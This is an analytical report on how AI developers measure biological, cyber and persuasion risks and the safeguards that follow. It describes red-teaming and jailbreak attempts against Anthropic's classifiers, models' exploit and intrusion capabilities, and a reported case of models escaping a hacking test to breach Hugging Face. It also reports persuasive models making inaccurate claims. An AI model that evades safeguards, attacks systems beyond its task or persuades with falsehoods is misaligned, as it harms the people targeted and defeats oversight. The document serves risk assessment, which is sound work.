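If the reanalysis is right, part of the gap between question tests and laboratory results came from how novices used the model. Unlike the experts who write question tests, the novices often asked vague questions and could not tell when an answer was wrong. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when people probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. This part of the gap is fairly cheap to study because researchers can give models the same badly worded questions without hiring anyone to work in a laboratory.

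### Cost and delay

The difference in price between a laboratory trial and a set of questions is smaller than it appears. METR (2026), in an essay by one of the trial's researchers, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. The LAB-Bench figure is well above SecureBio's estimate that a benchmark costs at most hundreds of thousands of dollars. METR also points out that models now beat most new benchmarks within months, so a developer that wants to rule out danger has to keep paying for new ones.

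Question tests have a bigger advantage in speed, since the Active Site trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks in the laboratory could begin. According to METR, the main obstacle to further trials is finding people able to run them. Money is less of a problem, partly because most costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward.

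AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the researchers added two of them, one only in the final week. They published their results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The reanalysis took until November. The best evidence about what AI can do for a novice in a laboratory is therefore about models more than a year old.

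METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests, which companies would still run on every model, are measuring the right things. If a trial revealed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten its safeguards, but only on a model it still controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded. METR also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards can take months to build.

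Trials with experienced scientists would be even harder to run. According to METR, expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and such work needs closer oversight. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, so its results do not address Sørensen's objection that developers pay too much attention to novices. Anthropic's recent trials partly address it, but they involved only written work.

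Developers have kept adding tests that need no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several from OpenAI's November report. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it tries to do simulated laboratory work. In the same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI presents this benchmark as a way to make models more useful to scientists, not as a test for misuse. These tests are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they don't measure how hard it is to do the work by hand.

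### What the gap means for the streetlight claim

Zhang and colleagues and Active Site tested largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models made novices about four times as accurate on computer tasks and perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. The interval for the laboratory estimate ends at 2.62, just below the start of the interval for the computer tasks, 2.63. The two ratios measure different things and should not be compared too literally, but the pattern fits a streetlight effect, because the benefit is large on the computer tasks, where researchers can measure it quickly, and small and uncertain in the laboratory, where measuring it takes a year.

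The laboratory trial did not rule out a modest effect, and models have improved since, so the danger may not be confined to question tests, where it is easiest to measure. A developer that had looked only at those tests would probably have overestimated what its models could do for novices in 2025, but it might have been roughly right about what later models would be able to do for them.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in that decision was the uplift Anthropic had found in its trial on written plans. So this small trial helped trigger some of the strictest safeguards in the industry before anyone had good evidence from a laboratory. This fits the last two links of the streetlight chain, from measurement to safeguards.

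It also fits a concern about severity. A company that fears a pandemic has good reason to act on early, imperfect evidence, since better evidence may come too late. The companies' funding of the laboratory trial, through the Frontier Model Forum, also suggests a concern about severity. The companies may have funded it to show that the models were safe, but its planners assumed that the models would double the completion rate.

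Even a good laboratory trial doesn't directly measure the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the trial's results came out, and 0.2% among those who answered again afterwards. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that much of the danger depends on things such trials can't measure, such as who would want to cause an outbreak and whether they could get the materials.

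If developers chose their priorities by how easily they could run experiments on people, biology would be an odd place to start. Researchers can measure whether a model changes someone's political opinions in a single online session, without a laboratory, safety training or ethical review of work with viruses. Biology has question tests that are easy to run, but its most realistic human trials are among the hardest in the field.

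## Filters that depend on a clear topic boundary

Question tests and uplift trials measure what a model can do, or how much it helps people. Developers can also measure how well a safeguard works, which can be easy even when the risk is hard to measure. Nobody knows how many attacks Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons have prevented, if any. But Anthropic can measure how many forbidden requests the filters block, how many harmless ones they block by mistake, and how much computing power they use. These measurements are useful because the filters cover a narrow subject with fairly clear boundaries.

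### How Anthropic builds the classifiers

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of subjects that a filter should block or allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes one for chemical weapons. Its forbidden subjects include acquiring, producing and weaponizing any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and evading the controls on buying chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. Anthropic therefore took much of the boundary from a list governments had already agreed on.

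The permitted list is longer and covers household chemicals, school laboratory work and even very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes subjects unrelated to chemistry, both harmless ones, such as persuasive essays, and harmful ones, such as ransomware and attacks on power grids. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with ransomware, but it listed the subject as permitted to train this filter to flag only chemical weapons, because other safeguards are meant to cover other harms.

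The researchers turn the lists into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model that rarely refuses anything writes example requests for each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers reword and translate the examples to add variety, and mix in harmless conversations from other sources.
3. They train one model to classify requests and another to classify answers. The second model updates its estimate with every word or word fragment, so it can stop an answer partway through.
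4. They choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it. The aim is to stop as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits.

The filter became much worse at catching attacks when Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on the permitted list. Without those examples, a filter raises too many false alarms about harmless chemistry, so the researchers have to make it more lenient toward everything, including attacks.

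For the biological filter on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category of uses that could be legitimate but are relevant to making weapons. The filter is mainly meant to deny an attacker the repeated, detailed help that a long project would require. Anthropic did not design it to hide single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

### Attacks blocked, refusals and cost

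A filter could block every attack by refusing every request, so its success rate means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions past an early prototype, and paid out $95,000. Nobody got all ten answered in enough detail, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

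They then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with thousands of automatically generated attacks and 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that Claude already produces while answering. The probe screens all traffic, adds almost no computation, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which assesses the request and the answer together.

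| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without the filter | Human testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic reports that the new system cut refusals by 87%, measured from a starting rate of 0.38% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later version of the old design, which refused 0.073%. Compared with that version, the new system cut refusals by only about a third.

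The two results on attacks come from different kinds of test, so they are not directly comparable either. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison. Human testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new design. The new filter is probably harder to beat, but with numbers this small, luck could explain part of the difference.

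### The same filter on a rare topic and a common one

The refusal rates are low partly because few people ask about anything close to chemical weapons. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests on its topic and never blocks a request on any other topic. If the topic makes up 0.1% of traffic, 1,000 of every million requests are on it. If ten of those are harmful, the filter wrongly blocks about 20 of the 990 harmless ones.

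The developer then applies an equally accurate filter to a topic that makes up 20% of traffic, or 200,000 requests in every million. If ten of these are again harmful, the filter blocks about 4,000 harmless requests. To get back to 20, the developer would have to reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.01%.

The common topic might also attract more attackers. If 1% of its requests were harmful, as in the rare topic, it would receive 2,000 harmful requests, and a much larger share of the blocks would be correct. But the filter would still block 3,960 harmless requests per million, so almost as many legitimate users would have reason to complain.

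Real filters behave somewhat like this. The version that raised the overall refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary chemistry conversations. On standard sets of chemistry questions, it wrongly blocked 1.5% of the easier ones and 26% of the expert-level ones. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. Still, a filter that rarely blocks harmless requests on average can block those from specialists much more often.

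### Requests that attackers and defenders share

Almost nobody has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to produce a nerve agent. Hacking is harder to filter, partly because so many of Anthropic's customers write software and partly because legitimate and malicious requests can be identical. A company's security engineer might ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw needs fixing. An intruder might send the same request, and a filter that reads only the conversation cannot tell them apart, however well Anthropic trains it.

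Anthropic built a hacking filter even though the same work can serve either attack or defense. In June 2026 it released one model as Claude Fable 5, for the public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some filters removed, for a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the hacking filter on Fable 5 has the same two-stage design as the weapons filters and deliberately blocks this dual-use work. Anthropic put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner.

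In its launch post, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, triggered in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also a share of whole sessions, so it is hard to compare with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, but the new filters probably trigger far more often.

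Anthropic drew a finer boundary in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides hacking-related work into prohibited uses, high-risk uses that could serve attack or defense, and benign uses. The filter blocks the first two for the general public. The underlying test is whether a skill helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

The rule on searching for software flaws shows how the test works. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the rule uses the material in a request as a clue to who sent it. The clue is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

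On most interfaces, a request that the filter flags goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. A security engineer whom the filter wrongly flags therefore still gets some help, but so does an attacker, so the filter withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. In one test of writing exploits, the filter on Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

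Anthropic also loosens its filters for users it has vetted. Security professionals can apply for this access through its Cyber Verification Program. In September the program offered Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. The company had already made similar exemptions from its biological filter in 2025, for organizations that it knew, that had basic security and that had followed its rules. Vetting helps because it provides information that the conversation doesn't. But every customer takes work to vet, and a vetted user can still misuse the access.

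A filter that works well can make it harder for outsiders to check what the model behind it can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Which half of the filter is hard to measure

Anthropic can test the hacking filter against attacks about as easily as it can test the weapons filters. It built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete a set of short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards, but on only 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest on a similar set of safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. But testers at the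 UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about hacking within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

False alarms are harder to count, because someone has to decide which requests were harmless. Anthropic took a sample of hacking-related sessions and had a language model judge which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. But the judge, like the filter, had to infer the user's purpose from the conversation alone. If an intruder posed convincingly as a defender, the judge could count a correct block as a mistake.

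The tests of the chemical filter also rely on language models as judges, and Sharma and colleagues found that these judges had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions. But people who disagree about whether a chemical belongs on the forbidden list can check the treaty. Hacking has no equivalent treaty, so Anthropic had to write its own categories of hacking.

Biology does not always have a clear boundary either. Anthropic worried that Mythos 5 could help expert teams develop new weapons, which a list of known threats cannot fully cover. It therefore gave Fable 5 another filter, which restricts advanced biological research more broadly, and planned to give vetted scientists access to the full model. This arrangement is much like the one for hacking. The narrow, easily tested filter suits known weapons, and Anthropic added broader restrictions as its concerns grew.

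### Two reasons to fund a filter that can be tested

A company might fund a measurable filter because the measurements show that it works. A company that cares only about safety has good reason to prefer a safeguard that stops 95% of test attacks over one whose effect nobody can estimate. Measurement also helps engineers improve a safeguard, since they can see whether each change makes it better. Anthropic probably needed to test each design to cut the computing overhead from 23.7% to about 1% without weakening the filter.

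The other possibility is that the company funds the filter because it can show the results. A low refusal rate reassures customers, and a high block rate reassures regulators. Neither figure measures how large the risk was before filtering, and a filter that removes 95% of a small risk may do less good than a crude safeguard that removes 20% of a large one.

Sharma and colleagues tried to connect their results to actual danger. They imagined a 50-step project in which an attacker using an unfiltered model has a 95% chance of success at each step. Based on their most successful tester, they assumed that an attacker facing the filter would get full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, and would succeed at 95% of the steps with full help and half of those with partial help. That lowers the average chance of success per step to 77%, and the chance of completing the project from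 about 8% to about two in a million.

The calculation shows why even a leaky filter could matter a lot for a long, difficult project. But the researchers present it only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can often recover from a mistake by asking again. The testers' success rate came from an experiment, while the number of steps and the chances of success at each one were assumptions. The model also leaves out the number of people who would attempt such a project.

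Anthropic's record fits the first explanation better, though not perfectly. A company concerned mainly with appearances would have little reason to publish the prototype's 44% refusal rate or the 26% error rate on expert chemistry questions. It would also have little reason to extend its filters to hacking, where it knew they would block legitimate work and where the results would look worse. But Anthropic announced the 2026 system using the more flattering of two possible comparisons. Figures like these also could not reveal the eleven-month gap in the biological filter's coverage of contractors' conversations.

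The two explanations also become harder to separate over time. Once a company can easily test a filter, the filter improves, and its good results justify further investment. A safeguard that nobody knows how to test doesn't improve this way, so it can fall behind even if the company never cared about appearances. The early investment can also help with other filters. For its hacking filter, Anthropic reused a design that it had spent more than a year refining on weapons.

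## Cyber capability, which is easy to test, and cyber harm, which is not

A model's hacking skill seems to be easier to measure than its biological skill, whereas the streetlight explanation implies that hacking got weaker safeguards because it is harder to measure. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were stepping up their biological tests. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, this work is harder than cybersecurity testing, which researchers can do in digital environments. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) summarizes the same article, in which an AI safety expert warned of a "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

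The harm from that skill is much harder to measure. It depends on who else has the model, how quickly software makers fix flaws in their products, and how well the targets defend themselves.

### How researchers test hacking

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag exercise. A researcher hides a secret string, the "flag", in a computer system that has a security flaw, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A program can check the string, so nobody has to grade essays or agree on an answer key. A cyber range is a larger version in which the model has to get through a simulated network of many machines.

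The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used both kinds of test on Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A newer version later completed all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

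Researchers can also test hacking on real software, whereas in biology they have to use stand-ins, such as a harmless virus or a well-studied protein. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a copy of a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to that version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it needed less than 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw in the core of an operating system.

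OpenAI also ran automated tests and gave early access to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from OpenAI and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Break the security of real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
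| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out an attack with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion (Irregular) | Avoid defenses | 51% | 52% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws in software, nearly all previously unknown | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

A model can pass some of these tests by remembering an old flaw. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different old flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

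New tests can also be expensive. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a testing company, EquiStamp, that was asked to build a benchmark from serious flaws nobody had published. To do so responsibly, it would have had to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as Active Site's laboratory trial. Hacking tests can also cause the harm they are supposed to measure. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July happened when models taking a hacking test attacked systems outside the test.

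### Why a test score does not measure harm

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in a common database program. Its test score is the same whether the program's maker uses it first and fixes the flaw, making everyone who installs the update safer, or a criminal uses it first to break into systems that run the program.

Fixing a flaw also takes time, and publishing the fix can help attackers by showing them what was wrong. ExploitBench measures roughly how well a model can use a fix to attack the flaw, since it gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it. A model that does well could endanger anyone who has not yet installed the update. The number of people at risk depends on how quickly companies and individuals update their software, which no test of the model can measure.

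The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. AISI's ranges have no defenders watching for intruders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it plans to add monitoring and active responses to its ranges. This gap looks fairly easy to fix, but it may matter a lot for interpreting current scores, because Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, the skill that active defenders would test most.

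Predicting who will attack is harder. A company can restrict its own model, but it cannot stop other developers from publishing similar ones. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and its later tests found a smaller gap. Those tests covered progress only to February 2026, so they do not show how long open-weight models will take to match Mythos Preview. The value of restricting a model depends heavily on that delay and on how much defenders get done in the meantime.

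### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking show the same split between skill and harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the three tiers for cyber offense "measurable thresholds". A model is in the lowest tier if it offers no more than public resources do, or helps with known methods of attack. It reaches the middle tier if it greatly helps small organizations expand their attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with extra protection against attack.

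The highest tier is the same as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

Whether a target is hardened depends on its defenders, so the threshold rises as they improve. If software makers used AI to fix most of their flaws, a model that had reached the highest tier could drop below it without changing. That makes some sense, since the model would be less dangerous. But a model's tier also depends on which targets the testers choose and how well protected they judge those targets to be.

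Astra is an example. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. One of its successes was an attack on a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the protection that normally contains such attacks. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold. That threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI must have relied partly on judgment, even though it had much more direct evidence than any biology test provides.

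The thresholds also leave out most of what determines net harm. OpenAI's middle tier for biology specifies the type of attacker (a novice) and the tools the novice would otherwise have. The highest cyber tier specifies neither, and none of the cyber tiers accounts for how quickly defenders fix flaws or whether they have the same model.

OpenAI considers harm separately when it designs safeguards. Its catastrophe scenarios include a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. For each one, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money an attacker would need. This is closer to measuring uplift, but it does not show how much the model would help defenders.

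### From Mythos Preview to Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use the model to find flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

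Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so no threshold required this decision. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Anthropic went straight from test results to one of its strongest safeguards, skipping the third link of the streetlight chain.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding roughly 150 organizations to the about 50 already involved. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters on hacking and biology.

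Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

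The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no public benchmark of that skill still had room for higher scores. Epoch AI instead looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 major organizations recorded, which was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations had also begun searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code.

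Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. This difference affects the balance between attack and defense because attackers need both skills, while defenders can fix a flaw without exploiting it, although a working exploit helps them confirm that the flaw is real. The best-measured improvement was therefore in exploitation, which attackers need more than defenders do.

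Even with good tests, experts disagreed about how unusual the progress was. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the same generation of models as still "on trend" in their abilities.

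OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It put Astra in isolated testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, added protection for its weights, and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused any internal use of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

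OpenAI took 25 days to determine whether the model met the Critical threshold for hacking, and announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. Anthropic had spent 15 months in a similar position with biology without establishing whether its models could give novices dangerous help. This difference in time is probably the best evidence that hacking skill is easier to test than biological uplift.

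OpenAI released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code proving that a flaw was real under the normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore relies partly on vetting users.

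Some of the new safeguards were a response to the Hugging Face breach rather than to a test score. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure the systems it used, and held back some larger training runs until it had stricter rules. It restarted the main run on August 28. The breach happened because OpenAI failed to control its own models, not because someone misused them, but it showed that the models' hacking skill could do damage outside a laboratory.

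### What counts of flaws and attacks can show

Counts of real flaws and attacks come closer to measuring harm than test scores do, but they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI found a jump in recorded flaws, which could mean that defenders were fixing them before criminals discovered them. It could also mean that everyone had many more updates to install before attackers exploited the flaws.

A count of breaches comes closer to measuring harm, but it does not show how many would have happened without AI. It also counts a breach that exposed ten people's records the same as one that exposed ten million people's.

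The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit can mislead too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flaws recorded in a year rise from 50,000 to 100,000 while attackers exploit 2% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, even though the share stays the same.

But defenders may have found most of the additional flaws, including some that would have been dangerous if attackers had found them first. Such data don't include the attacks that defenders prevented, so neither the share nor the total can show whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more.

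Uplift trials are informative because they have a comparison group, and none of these figures has one. To measure the net effect of Mythos Preview, for example, researchers would need to know how many attacks would have occurred if Anthropic had released it to everyone, or to nobody. They might get a rough estimate by comparing Glasswing's partners with similar organizations that joined later, although Anthropic did not choose the partners at random.

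Still, cyberattacks are common enough to count, so researchers can at least check whether their predictions about harm are roughly right. Biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that the safeguards are working.

### What the sequence shows

The measurement explanation fits how quickly two developers acted in 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, soon after striking test results. Both companies cited their models' capabilities as the reason.

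But the tests had detected a real change. Mythos Preview and Astra broke into software that people use every day, and a company worried only about harm would also have responded. Because the test results and the danger changed together, the speed of the response supports both explanations.

The order in which safeguards arrived is more informative. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and OpenAI set its first thresholds for hacking and biology in the same document that year. If ease of measurement determined the order, hacking should have received strict safeguards first. Instead, OpenAI was preparing safeguards for High biological capability in June 2025 and did not treat a model as High in hacking until February 2026. Anthropic had filters for biological weapons more than a year before it restricted hacking on Fable 5.

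Defenders of the streetlight explanation could reply that hacking tests gave no cause for alarm until recently. According to AISI, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. This probably explains much of the delay, but it means the test results mattered more than how easy the tests were to run.

Uncertainty about net harm may also have kept Anthropic from setting a threshold for hacking, but the company set thresholds for biology despite similar uncertainty. It treated hacking differently mainly because defenders might use the same abilities, a reason that had little to do with ease of testing.

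There may be a smaller streetlight effect within cybersecurity. The most demanding tests and the highest thresholds concern new attacks on well-protected systems, where a model either breaks in or doesn't. But a model could also do a lot of damage by helping people carry out familiar attacks on poorly protected targets faster and more often, and a test of a single break-in measures little of that damage.

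However, OpenAI's framework is meant for rare disasters, so the company has reason to concentrate on the most advanced attacks. Other developers have also published open models that may be good enough for simpler attacks, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them.

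## Persuasion, where effects are measured but no threshold follows

Hacking tests measure skill well but harm badly, and the gap is even wider for persuasion. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, but it is very hard to say how much damage a given shift would do. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and later listed it again without risk tiers, while Anthropic mentioned it only in a footnote. Ease of measurement does not neatly explain this treatment, because persuasion experiments are large, quick and fairly consistent.

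### Measuring a change of opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.

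Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points, and talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more than size. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence increased the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

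The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

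Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further.

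Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. That restriction cut the factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, so the models' advantage probably comes from how much information they can supply.

OpenAI's 2023 framework defined levels of persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders, and this experiment makes much the same comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compares developers. Its participants talked with a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and its controls included a placebo video. Persuasion therefore supplies the first two links of the streetlight chain, a usable proxy and a number that a company can report, at least as well as biology does.

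### From opinions to actions

A stated opinion is only a proxy for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions and give money to the organizations behind them. Talking with a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

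The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign. The models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but they got signatures mainly from people who already did. A developer that tested only for changes in opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilize supporters. The evidence that the two effects are unrelated is not very strong, though, because one study compared only 15 versions and the other only eight.

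In the trial with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is a real action, but it is unclear whether a model could as easily get people to do something costly or dangerous.

### Why a shift in opinion is not yet a severe harm

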